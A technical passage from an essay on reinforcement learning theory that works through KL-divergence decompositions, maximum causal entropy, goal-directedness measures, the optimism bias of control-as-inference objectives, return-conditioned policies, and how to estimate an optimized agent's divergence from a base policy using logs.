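The action terms and directed information coincide in one special case. Suppose the base policy doesn't read its observations at all, as with a script that issues commands in fixed proportions whatever the server replies. Its causally conditioned probability is then just $\pi_0(a^T)$. Let $P(a^T)$ be the overall probability that the optimized agent produces a given sequence of actions, averaged over everything it might have observed. Multiplying and dividing by $P(a^T)$ inside the logarithm splits the action terms in two:

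$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a^T\,\|\,o^T)}{\pi_0(a^T)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a^T\,\|\,o^T)}{P(a^T)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\frac{P(a^T)}{\pi_0(a^T)}\right]$$

$$=I(o^T\to a^T)+D\big(P(a^T)\,\|\,\pi_0(a^T)\big)$$

The directed information measures how much the agent's actions respond to its observations. The KL divergence between the distributions over action sequences measures changes visible to someone who saw only the actions. That divergence is zero when the base produces each sequence as often as the optimized agent does. Tsur and colleagues use this case to write directed information as a KL divergence. Directed information is therefore the smallest divergence that an agent can have from any base policy that ignores observations.

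Suppose the coin-copying agent runs for 100 tosses and the base policy types heads or tails at random. At each step the agent types the right answer with probability 1 and the base policy does so with probability 1/2, so each step contributes 1 bit and the total is 100 bits. Without the coin results, the agent's typing has the same distribution as the base policy's, so all 100 bits are directed information from the tosses to the typing.

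An agent that types heads every time is also 100 bits from this base, but none of that is directed information, because its actions don't depend on the coin. If the base instead types heads nine times in ten, the copying agent still has 1 bit of directed information per toss, but the difference between its distribution of actions and the base's adds 0.74 bits, for a total of 1.74. An agent that copies correctly only nine times in ten has 0.53 bits of directed information per toss.

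This decomposition shouldn't be applied when the base policy reads its observations, which is the normal case for language-model agents. If the base model also copies the coin, the action terms are zero, but the directed information is still 1 bit per toss. Directed information then measures how much the agent reacts to its observations, which training may not have changed.

It is also harder to compute, because $P(a^T)$ requires an average over every sequence of observations the agent might have received, whereas the action terms need only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the logged actions. Tiomkin and Tishby's own version falls between the two cases. They compare each action with its probability given the previous state and action, so only the newest observation adds to their total.

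### The principle of maximum causal entropy

Causal entropy became widely known through inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from examples of behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same examples, and Ziebart's principle of maximum causal entropy resolves this ambiguity by choosing the most random policy that matches what the demonstrator achieved.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set this out for a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state $s_t$ contains everything in the history that matters. A list of features $\phi(s,a)$ describes what a demonstrator might care about. For a driver it might include speed and the number of lane changes. The problem, leaving out the discount factor that gives later steps less weight, is

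$$\max_\pi\;H(a^T\,\|\,s^T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The policy's probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1 in every state. Matching the features is enough to match the demonstrator's reward, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. Each constraint acquires a multiplier $\theta$, and these multipliers turn out to serve as the reward weights. The solution is a softmax policy, which makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its value:

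$$\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=\exp\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big),\qquad V(s_t)=\ln\sum_a\exp Q(s_t,a)$$

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

These equations run backwards from the last step. The value $V$ is a smooth version of the maximum over actions. The formula takes a plain average over next states because the agent chooses its actions but not their outcomes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) uses this version. To find $\theta$, the algorithm computes the softmax policy for a trial reward, compares its feature totals with the demonstrator's, adjusts the weights and repeats.

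For the web shop, suppose a rollback is worth 1, a working patch 2 and a failed patch 0. The risky action then has $Q=0.2\times 2=0.4$ and the safe one has $Q=1$. The softmax policy takes the risk with probability $e^{0.4}/(e^{0.4}+e^{1})$, about 0.35. It chooses the better option more often but not always, so the method can treat a demonstrator's occasional poor choice as a random mistake.

High causal entropy means staying close to random behaviour, so Ziebart's principle amounts to minimising the action terms from a uniform base policy. If we replace the uniform base with another policy $\pi_0$, the solution becomes $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\exp Q(s,a)$, and the sum inside $V$ is also weighted by $\pi_0$. If the web-shop base takes the risk with probability 0.1, the new policy takes it with probability 0.06.

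The causal form matters here because the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the environment's randomness. Gleave and Toyer show that trajectory entropy equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". The bonus is zero in a deterministic environment, so methods based on either entropy agree. When the environment is random, using trajectory entropy instead of causal entropy produces policies that are too optimistic about how random transitions will turn out, as the next section explains.

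Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, describes a ball that enters a device through one of three openings. The first opening leads to two exits and the other two lead to a single shared exit, so there are four routes. Treating the four routes as equally likely maximises the ordinary entropy, but it gives the first opening a probability of one half only because that opening has two exits. Maximising the entropy of the opening first, and then of the exit given the opening, gives each opening a probability of one third.

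Ziebart and colleagues defend the step-by-step procedure by arguing that inference at any moment should ignore constraints on future observations. Janzing finds this argument insufficient to justify the procedure for a cause and its effect. He derives it instead from the assumption that one mechanism sets the cause and a separate one turns the cause into the effect. That assumption is natural for agents, because the policy and the environment are usually different systems.

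*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle to models of very large populations of agents. It measures causal entropy per step because the runs have no end.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the same machinery around. Instead of inferring which goal an agent has, they ask how strongly its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a given one. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes, they construct the softmax policies $\pi_\beta$ for every level of competence $\beta$, from random choice to perfect optimisation. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the predictive advantage of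 the best of these policies over random guessing:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\tfrac{1}{m}\big)\Big]$$

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting softmax policy also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. This policy's average log-probability is −0.50 and that of a random guess is −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

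MEG is closely related to the action terms, since it equals the smallest divergence from random behaviour that any policy needs to achieve the agent's average utility. The average log-probability under $\pi_\beta$ depends on the agent only through that average, so MEG does too. Suppose a second mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the right but only 60% of the time when it is on the left. It also succeeds 80% of the time overall and scores 0.19, although its behaviour is 0.36 nats from random. The difference is structure that the goal doesn't explain.

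Doubling every utility leaves the goal unchanged, but with $\beta$ fixed, the softmax formula then puts more probability on the best actions, so the mouse that always succeeds appears to pursue the doubled version more strongly. MEG gives both versions the same score because it uses a family of policies in which $\beta$ can vary. When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search over a class of utility functions and take the highest score. If a neural network represents the class, the search may miss the best candidate, so the result is a lower bound.

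They tested the measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which wind pushes the agent towards a cliff with probability 0.3. As they replaced more of an optimal policy's moves with random ones, from 10% up to 90%, the score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the optimal policy for each size. The score for the stated goal fell as the goal grew, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying. The score without a specified utility stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at that narrower target.

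The experiments were small, and the method has limits that matter for language models. It requires running other policies in the same environment, so a log alone isn't enough. Almost any deterministic agent gets the maximum score if the goal can be a function of its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different states. Because MEG uses random behaviour as its baseline, a base model that already pursues a goal well will score highly even before further optimization.

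Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible, but some of their counterexamples are weak. They say the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards things it can't affect, because wandering at random in a maze with no cheese is as good as searching. But MEG gives every policy a score of zero in that case, as they partly concede in a footnote. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If all outcomes have the same utility, the softmax policies are all uniform and the score is again zero.

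Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how goals are described is much stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or not to be hungry, and someone has to choose the variables before the measure can be computed. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score depends heavily on this choice. They present the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and add that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goals. This claim is more modest than the one Rajcic and Søgaard attack, and their argument does not refute it.

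They also object that the framework treats an agent as acting alone in a random environment. Two mice competing for one piece of cheese must each guess what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Agents that deal with people or other models do face this problem. The action terms avoid it whenever those others are part of an environment that both policies share.

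## What goes wrong when chance is treated as a choice

When two agents face the same transition kernel, the environment terms cancel in the divergence between them. But a planning algorithm searches for a good policy using simulated trajectories, and these may follow dynamics more favourable than the real ones. If improving the simulated environment is penalised no more heavily than changing the policy, the search produces an agent that relies on better luck than it will have in the real environment.

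### Two objectives and their backups

Suppose an agent earns a reward $r(h,a)$ for each action, and we want a policy that earns a lot without moving far from the base. A natural objective is the expected total reward minus the trajectory KL:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_t r(h_t,a_t)\Big]-D(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

Here $P_0$ is the base policy in the real environment, and each nat of divergence subtracts one unit of reward, which corresponds to a temperature of 1. The solution depends on which distributions $P$ the algorithm may choose. In what I'll call the frozen objective, it may change only the policy, so $P$ uses the real kernel $K$ and the penalty consists of the action terms alone. In the free objective, it may also replace $K$ with an invented kernel, and the penalty also includes the environment terms.

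One fact solves both. Let $p_0(z)$ be a base distribution over outcomes with values $v(z)$, and define $Z=\sum_z p_0(z)e^{v(z)}$ and $p^*(z)=p_0(z)e^{v(z)}/Z$. Then $v=\ln(p^*/p_0)+\ln Z$, and substituting this gives

$$\sum_z p(z)v(z)-D(p\,\|\,p_0)=\ln Z-D(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The right side is largest when $p=p^*$, and its value is then $\ln Z$, the log of the mean exponential. Both objectives use this result for the agent's choice among actions, working backwards from the last step:

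$$V(h)=\ln\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid h)\,e^{Q(h,a)}$$

They differ in how they value an action whose result is uncertain. Writing $h'$ for the history after observation $o$ arrives, the two backups are

$$Q_{\text{free}}(h,a)=r(h,a)+\ln\sum_o K(o\mid h,a)\,e^{V(h')}$$

$$Q_{\text{frozen}}(h,a)=r(h,a)+\sum_o K(o\mid h,a)\,V(h')$$

The free version also maximises over the observation, as if the agent could choose it. The log of the mean exponential is never below the plain mean. The two are equal when every possible observation has the same value, as in a deterministic environment, where only one observation is possible.

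### A sure payoff against a gamble

Let the agent choose between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The base policy picks each half the time. The free objective values the gamble at

$$\ln\big(0.2\,e^{3}+0.8\,e^{0}\big)=\ln 4.82=1.57$$

and the frozen objective values it at $0.2\times 3=0.6$. The free solution replaces the real winning probability of 0.2 with $0.2e^3/4.82$, about 0.83. The resulting policy gambles with probability $e^{1.57}/(e^{1.57}+e^{1})$, which is 64%, while the frozen policy gambles 40% of the time.

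| | Free | Frozen | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble | 1.57 | 0.60 | – |
| Winning probability assumed | 0.83 | 0.20 | – |
| Probability of gambling | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average payoff the plan predicts | 1.96 | 0.84 | – |
| Average payoff in the real environment | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The free objective produces a policy that does worse than the random base policy it started from. Its penalty is 0.63 nats, of which 0.59 comes from assuming luckier outcomes than the environment produces and only 0.04 from the change in the agent's own behaviour.

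The distortion grows with the size of the prize. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.001 is worth 0.1 on average, but its value under the free objective is about $100-\ln 1000$, or 93. The probability enters only through its logarithm, so under this objective a penalty of 6.9 nats is enough to make the win certain.

### Control as inference

The free objective arises from a well-known way of treating decisions as a problem in probability. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives each step a yes-or-no variable that marks the step as "optimal" with probability $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the step's reward. (Rewards must be at most zero for this to be a probability, which only requires subtracting a constant.) Conditioning on every step being optimal makes a trajectory's probability proportional to its probability under the dynamics times the exponential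 of its total reward. Standard inference algorithms then give the agent's policy.

This calculation gives the free backup. Levine calls it peculiar, because one very good outcome can dominate the value of an action even when much worse outcomes are likely. Conditioning on optimality changes the probabilities of the starting state, the actions and the next states. The agent therefore plans as though it had some control over the dynamics, and is penalised for departing from the real ones. Under that assumption, it makes sense for its plan to leave out the unlikely disasters that make an action dangerous.

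The penalty for this removal can be very small. Suppose an untested patch to the web shop is worth 2 when it works, but one time in a hundred it destroys the customer database, a loss of 1,000. Its average value is about −8. The free objective assigns it $\ln(0.99\,e^{2})$, about 1.99, because removing the disaster from the imagined future adds a penalty of only 0.01 nats. A loss of a million would give the same figure. If the alternative is a rollback worth 1 and the base policy is uniform, the free policy applies the patch in 73% of runs, while the frozen policy applies it about once in 8,000.

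Levine corrects the problem by fixing the dynamics and the starting state at their real probabilities, which gives the plain-mean backup and the same policy as maximum causal entropy. He also gives the correction a probabilistic interpretation, in which the resulting policy produces the closest match to the optimistic trajectory distribution that an agent can reach by changing only its policy.

### Conditioning on a good outcome

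We can reproduce the free policy without any planning, by discarding runs. If the base policy makes the choice 1,000 times, it produces about 500 safe runs, 100 wins and 400 losses. We keep each run with probability $e^{\text{payoff}-3}$, which leaves all 100 wins, about 68 safe runs and 20 losses. Of the runs we keep, 64% are gambles, and 83% of those gambles are wins, as in the free solution. The same method works for any task, because the free optimum is the base distribution conditioned on an event whose probability for each run is proportional to the exponential of the run's total reward.

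Bayes' rule gives the general form. If $S$ is any event that depends on how a run turns out, conditioning on it changes both the action and observation probabilities:

$$P_0(a\mid h,S)=\pi_0(a\mid h)\,\frac{P_0(S\mid h,a)}{P_0(S\mid h)},\qquad P_0(o\mid h,a,S)=K(o\mid h,a)\,\frac{P_0(S\mid h,a,o)}{P_0(S\mid h,a)}$$

An agent can copy the actions taken in successful runs, but not the environment's random outcomes. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, warns against confusing the situations that appear in successful runs with those an imitator will meet, since the imitator "cannot re-create the luck".

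Russo proves, however, that if every run either succeeds or fails and the imitation is exact, an agent that imitates successful runs never has a lower success rate than the original. When the method fails, it barely changes the policy. In his example, two slot machines succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the base policy plays each half the time. Imitating the successful plays raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, about 1% of the possible gain.

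This seems to conflict with the gamble, where conditioning lowered the average payoff, but the two results condition on different events. When each run's chance of being kept is some function $f$ of its payoff, conditioning favours the actions with the highest average $f$. If that chance is proportional to the payoff, the average of $f$ ranks actions by their average payoff, so Russo's guarantee carries over to payoffs of any size. An exponential $f$ overweights rare large payoffs, and a high threshold discards every run below it. The table shows the average payoff in the gamble for an agent that copies the actions kept under each of several rules.

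| Runs kept | Probability of gambling | Real average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All (base policy) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| In proportion to payoff | 0.375 | 0.85 |
| In proportion to $e^{\text{payoff}}$ | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Payoff of at least 1 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Payoff above 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Russo proves that the relative improvement at a decision equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean of the success rates across the base policy's actions. In the second row, the improvement and the squared ratio are both 6.25%.

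Thresholds can help, as the fourth row shows, but they can also do harm if set too high. Russo simulates 100 slot machines. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, with most payoffs near 0 or 1, and one reliably pays about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds find the reliable machine much faster than the proportional rule does. When the threshold is raised past a certain point, the method instead selects machines that are poor on average but occasionally pay very well, and performance falls below the base policy's.

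*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) specifies tasks as events, such as a goal that the agent should reach at least once or a collision that a car should avoid at every step. For these tasks, the average of $e^{V}$ is the probability that the event occurs when the base policy makes the later choices, so the free backup ranks the next action sensibly. If 5% of overtaking attempts end in a crash, it gives overtaking a value of $\ln 0.95$, whereas a plain mean of log probabilities would give minus infinity to any action that might fail. But in the conditioned distribution, other drivers still always get out of the way. Fu and colleagues call the method risk-seeking when the dynamics are random, and also provide a version with frozen dynamics.

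### Policies that ask for a high return

In 2021 the Decision Transformer turned this kind of conditioning into a popular way of training agents. A model learns from recorded runs to predict the next action, given the situation and the return (the total reward the run went on to earn). To use it, the operator asks for a high return and the agent takes the action the model predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that this method can fail in a random environment no matter how much data the model is trained on.

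Their simplest test has three actions, which the recorded policy chose equally often. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average, and one of these pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If we ask for a return of 1, a third of the matching runs come from that gamble and two thirds from the safe action. An agent that copies those runs earns $\tfrac13(-2.5)+\tfrac23(1)$, or about −0.17, on average, while always choosing the safe action would earn 1.

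They also prove that an agent that copies the recorded runs matching a goal will reliably achieve it if and only if conditioning on that goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. In the chain rule, this means the divergence between the matching runs and all the recorded runs contains no environment terms. Conditioning on a particular return usually does change the environment's probabilities, because getting that return depends partly on luck.

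Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with a quantity that passes the test. It groups the recorded runs while a second network is trained to predict what the environment will do next from the group labels, and it adjusts the groups until the labels no longer improve the prediction. It then assigns each run its group's average return and trains the agent on those averages. Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, on the three-action test and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes failed to block the rightmost column, and half the recorded runs came from a player who exploited this. The other game was a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048. A perfect score is 1 on every task.

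| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action test | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is doubtful. The paper's text puts it at no more than 0.2, and a simpler network trained the same way scored 0.24, which fits the text better. The results come from only three training runs per method. On the other two tasks, ESPER beats the Decision Transformer by much more than the spread between runs. Its lead of 0.11 over conservative Q-learning in 2048 is less certain, because the standard deviations are 0.06 and 0.09. Training the Decision Transformer on twenty times as much data, five million frames, did not improve its performance in 2048.

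ESPER needs a usable model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. It mostly performed much like the Decision Transformer in the deterministic robot simulations where the Decision Transformer had done well. Yang and colleagues, whose own method separates what an agent can control from what it can't, later found an error in ESPER's original theory. The corrected guarantee requires a policy that remembers the whole history, and a goal that reveals nothing about the next state beyond what that history does.

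Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that conditioning on returns gives an optimal policy when the dynamics are nearly deterministic, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). Russo's analysis covers the common practice of fine-tuning language models on their successful outputs. Plain text generation has no environment randomness, so the imitator will face the same situations that appear in the successful outputs. This doesn't extend to an agent that calls tools. If its successful runs are mostly those in which the database didn't time out, its training data will contain few examples of how to recover from a time-out.

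### Paying for chance on purpose

Some formulations put a price on changes to the next state deliberately. In the linearly solvable control that Emanuel Todorov developed, the agent chooses the distribution over next states directly. It pays the KL divergence from the passive dynamics $p(s'\mid s)$, which describe what the system does when nobody controls it. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* presents the discrete-time version. The optimal value obeys the free backup, and setting $z=e^{V}$ turns it into

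$$z(s)=e^{r(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,z(s')$$

This equation is linear in $z$, so a computer can solve it with ordinary matrix methods, without searching over actions in every state. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* applies the approach to a mobile robot. The robot's motor command and the noise act through the same channel, so over a short time $h$ a command $u$ shifts the average movement by $uh$, while the noise has variance $\sigma^2h$. The KL divergence is then $u^2h/(2\sigma^2)$, which acts like a penalty on energy use. It is reasonable to count this divergence because the motors change where the robot is likely to go.

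The same formula can describe choices in a deterministic world. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, each move in a maze leads to one next position, so choosing the next state is the same as choosing an action, and the penalty is an action term. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* uses the model to infer animals' strategies from how they move. The formula would be wrong for the web shop because the agent can't choose how often the database times out.

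Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani's information-to-go has a different purpose. It adds up the information that an agent and its environment will process from the current step onwards, and a designer can trade that total against expected reward. The environment's part compares the real transition kernel with a fixed reference distribution over next states. Visiting situations with informative transitions therefore increases the total, but the kernel stays fixed, so the agent can't plan as if transitions were more favourable than they are.

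Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, give choice and chance separate prices. Each point in a decision tree has its own inverse temperature $\beta$, and a nat of divergence there costs $1/\beta$. With $p_0$ as the uncontrolled probability of each branch $x$, and $V(x)$ as the value after it, the value of a point in the tree is

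$$V=\frac1\beta\ln\sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{\beta\,[\,r(x)+V(x)\,]}$$

As $\beta$ grows without limit, this becomes the maximum, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it becomes the plain mean. Ordinary optimal control uses an infinite $\beta$ where the agent chooses and $\beta=0$ where the outcome is random. The free objective uses $\beta=1$ for both, and the frozen objective uses $\beta=1$ for the agent and $\beta=0$ for the environment. Freezing the environment therefore means putting an infinite penalty on changing it. Ortega and Braun also argue in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) that sequential decisions need more than one temperature.

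A negative $\beta$ describes an opponent who shifts the probabilities against the agent and incurs a penalty for doing so. The next table shows the gamble for different values of the environment's $\beta$, with the agent's own $\beta$ fixed at 1.

| Environment's $\beta$ | Meaning | Value of the gamble | Winning probability assumed | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+\infty$ | Agent chooses the outcome | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
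| 1 | Agent pays 1 per nat to change it | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 0 | Nobody controls it | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| −1 | Opponent pays 1 per nat to change it | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| $-\infty$ | Opponent chooses the outcome | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

### When to count the environment terms

The rows with negative $\beta$ are useful when the planner doesn't know the true kernel. If the web-shop team estimated the patch's success rate from a handful of attempts, the real rate may be lower, and the environment terms measure how far a pessimistic alternative lies from the estimate. A larger magnitude of $\beta$ then means the team trusts its data less. Ortega and Braun suggest a similar reading, in which a node's parameter reflects confidence in an estimate or an attitude to risk. Using a positive value to represent uncertainty would assume that every mistake in the model favours the agent. A negative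 $\beta$ is also appropriate for actual adversaries, but only at the points they control. In backgammon, the opponent's moves get a negative $\beta$, while the dice keep a $\beta$ of zero.

Letting the environment vary can also simplify computation. Linzner and Koeppl (2019), in *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes*, do this to plan for many interacting agents, where exact calculation is infeasible. The two processes they compare share a policy, so the KL penalty consists entirely of environment terms. They use this penalty to bound a log-likelihood from below, and they treat maximising that likelihood as equivalent to maximising expected reward. In a random environment the two objectives can lead to different policies, because the likelihood is the mean exponential of the reward, which favours gambles.

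Counting the terms is an error when chance neither favours nor opposes the agent and the planner knows its probabilities. The same error can affect measurement. The runs that survived the exponential filter are 0.63 nats from the base distribution, and an analyst might report that figure as the change in behaviour of an agent trained to copy them. But the agent's actions have moved by only 0.04 nats, and in use it will win one gamble in five, like any other agent. The larger figure would be right only if a harness discarded the losing runs before anyone used the results, a case that a later section covers.

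## Estimating the total from logs

Ordinary logs are enough to estimate the action terms, provided they record the optimized agent's runs in full on a sample of tasks. Each logged action contributes the log ratio of its probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the base policy, given the same history. The estimate is the sum of these log ratios within each run, averaged over all the runs.

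The base model assigns a probability to each action the optimized agent took, given the logged history before it. This requires one more pass over the logs, but no new runs with the base policy. Scoring needs to use each policy's own harness and sampling settings, and the sum includes only the tokens that count as the agent's action.

The agent makes two decisions in the web-shop example. If it pushes the patch, the patch works and it keeps the administrator account, the log ratios are 1.61 and 2.20, for a total of 3.81. A run that ends with a rollback has a total of −0.59. Over many runs, the average total approaches the true divergence of 0.69 nats.

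### Two ways to score a step

At each step we can record either the log ratio for the action the agent took, or the KL divergence between the two policies' full distributions over the next action:

$$d_t=\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)},\qquad k_t=D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

I'll call the sum of $d_t$ over a run the log-ratio estimate, and the sum of $k_t$ the per-step KL estimate. For a language model each token is a step, so computing $k_t$ requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

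The two estimates have the same mean because, as in the derivation of the chain rule, the average of $d_t$ at a given history is $k_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_t-k_t\mid h_t\big]=0$$

The running total of $d_t-k_t$ is therefore a martingale, meaning that its next increment has an expected value of zero whatever has happened so far. The total starts at zero, so its expected value at the end of a run is also zero, and both estimates have expected value $D(P\,\|\,P_0)$.

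If the gap between the two estimates doesn't average to roughly zero over many runs, the probabilities in the calculation are not the ones the agent sampled from. Someone may have scored the agent at the wrong temperature or with the wrong prompt.

One estimate can vary much more between runs than another. In the two-decision example, the standard deviation is 1.43 nats for the log-ratio estimate and 0.53 nats for the per-step KL estimate. To get a standard error of 0.05 nats, we would need about 820 runs with the log-ratio estimate and about 110 with the per-step KL estimate. If the agent faced only the choice between patch and rollback, the per-step KL estimate would be 0.51 nats in every run, so a single run would be enough.

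The difference between their variances is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_t d_t\Big)-\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_t k_t\Big)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(d_t\mid h_t)\big]+2\sum_{t<s}\mathrm{Cov}(d_t-k_t,\;k_s)$$

The first sum is the noise from the agent's random choices, and it is never negative. The second is positive if actions with unusually high log ratios tend to lead to histories where the policies differ more, as in the web shop, where pushing the patch can lead to the decision about the administrator account. The per-step KL estimate has the lower variance unless the second sum is negative enough to outweigh the first. *Filtered Monte Carlo* (1993) proves a related result for a broad class of simulation estimates, showing that replacing each part of a sum with its average given the past reduces the variance if a certain conditional correlation is positive.

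*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) states that the per-step KL estimate never has higher variance than the log-ratio estimate. That is true of any single step, but it can fail for a whole run. Suppose the optimized agent rolls back or patches with probability 1/2 each, while the base policy rolls back with probability 1/4 and patches with probability 3/4. After a patch, the optimized agent always runs the tests, while the base policy runs them one time in three. The log ratio is $\ln 2$ for a rollback run and $\ln(2/3)+\ln 3 = \ln 2$ for a patch run. The log-ratio estimate is therefore 0.69 in every run and has no variance, while the per-step KL estimate is 0.14 for a rollback run and 1.24 for a patch run. This requires the log ratios at different steps to offset each other, so I expect the per-step estimate to have the lower variance in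 most real cases.

People usually choose the log-ratio estimate because it takes less computation and storage. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) train teams of language models under a limit on KL divergence, and they use sampled log ratios because the exact version requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every token. Storing the full distributions for a run of 20,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would take two billion numbers per model. But an analyst who runs both models over the log together can compute $k_t$ as they go and store only one number per token.

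If the distributions have to be stored, merging the unlikely tokens saves space. Sun and colleagues save the probabilities of the tokens that are likely under either of their two models and merge the rest into a single entry. They use these merged distributions for training, but the same distributions can be used for measurement. By the chain rule, the full divergence equals the divergence between the merged distributions plus the average divergence within the merged entry, so merging can make the total too small but never too large.

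Whichever estimate an analyst uses, the standard error should come from the spread between runs. Tokens from the same run are not independent, because one early decision can affect everything after it. A thousand tokens from one run are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand from different runs.

### Averages that give the wrong number

Training software often reports KL divergence as an average per token or per step. A small average can add up to a large total, since 0.05 nats per step comes to 5 nats over 100 steps. Xie and colleagues monitor an average per message, which suits their purpose, but the total for a run of 20 messages is 20 times that average.

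Multiplying the runs' average per-step divergence by their average length can also give the wrong total when runs differ in length. Suppose half the runs have 10 steps and differ from the base by 0.01 nats per step, and the other half have 190 steps and differ by 0.09 nats per step. The average of the two rates is 0.05 and the average length is 100, so the estimate is 5 nats. The true figure is the average of 0.1 and 17.1, or 8.6 nats. Summing within each run before averaging across runs avoids this error.

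The distinction between 0.05 and 5 matters when someone wants to reuse old logs. It is possible to estimate how the optimized agent would perform from runs of the base policy by giving each run a weight equal to its probability under the optimized agent divided by its probability under the base. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how uneven these weights are, and $n$ weighted runs are worth roughly $n/(1+\chi^2)$ ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues prove that

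$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,P_0)\;\ge\;e^{D(P\|P_0)}-1$$

With a total of 5 nats, 1,000 base runs are worth at most about seven runs of the optimized agent. Mistaking the per-step average for the total would raise that limit to about 950. Sun and colleagues derive the inequality to show that small changes per token don't guarantee that training on stored runs will match training on fresh ones. They add that a weak guarantee doesn't prove that the training goes wrong.

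Another mistake is to average over the wrong runs. The next table shows several averages for the two-decision web-shop example, where the true divergence is 0.69 nats. A run succeeds if the site is up at the end, which happens after a rollback or a working patch.

| Runs | Quantity averaged | Result (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All runs of the optimized agent | Log ratio or per-step KL | 0.69 |
| All runs of the base policy | Per-step KL | 0.55 |
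| All runs of the base policy | Log ratio | −0.40 |
| Successful runs of the optimized agent | Log ratio | 0.07 |

The 0.55 estimate is too low because the two policies differ most at the decision about the administrator account, which the base policy reaches in only 2% of runs and the optimized agent in 10%. The error grows as training leads the agent more often into situations that the base policy almost never reaches. An analyst who has only base runs will have few or no examples of those situations and so cannot detect the error from the data.

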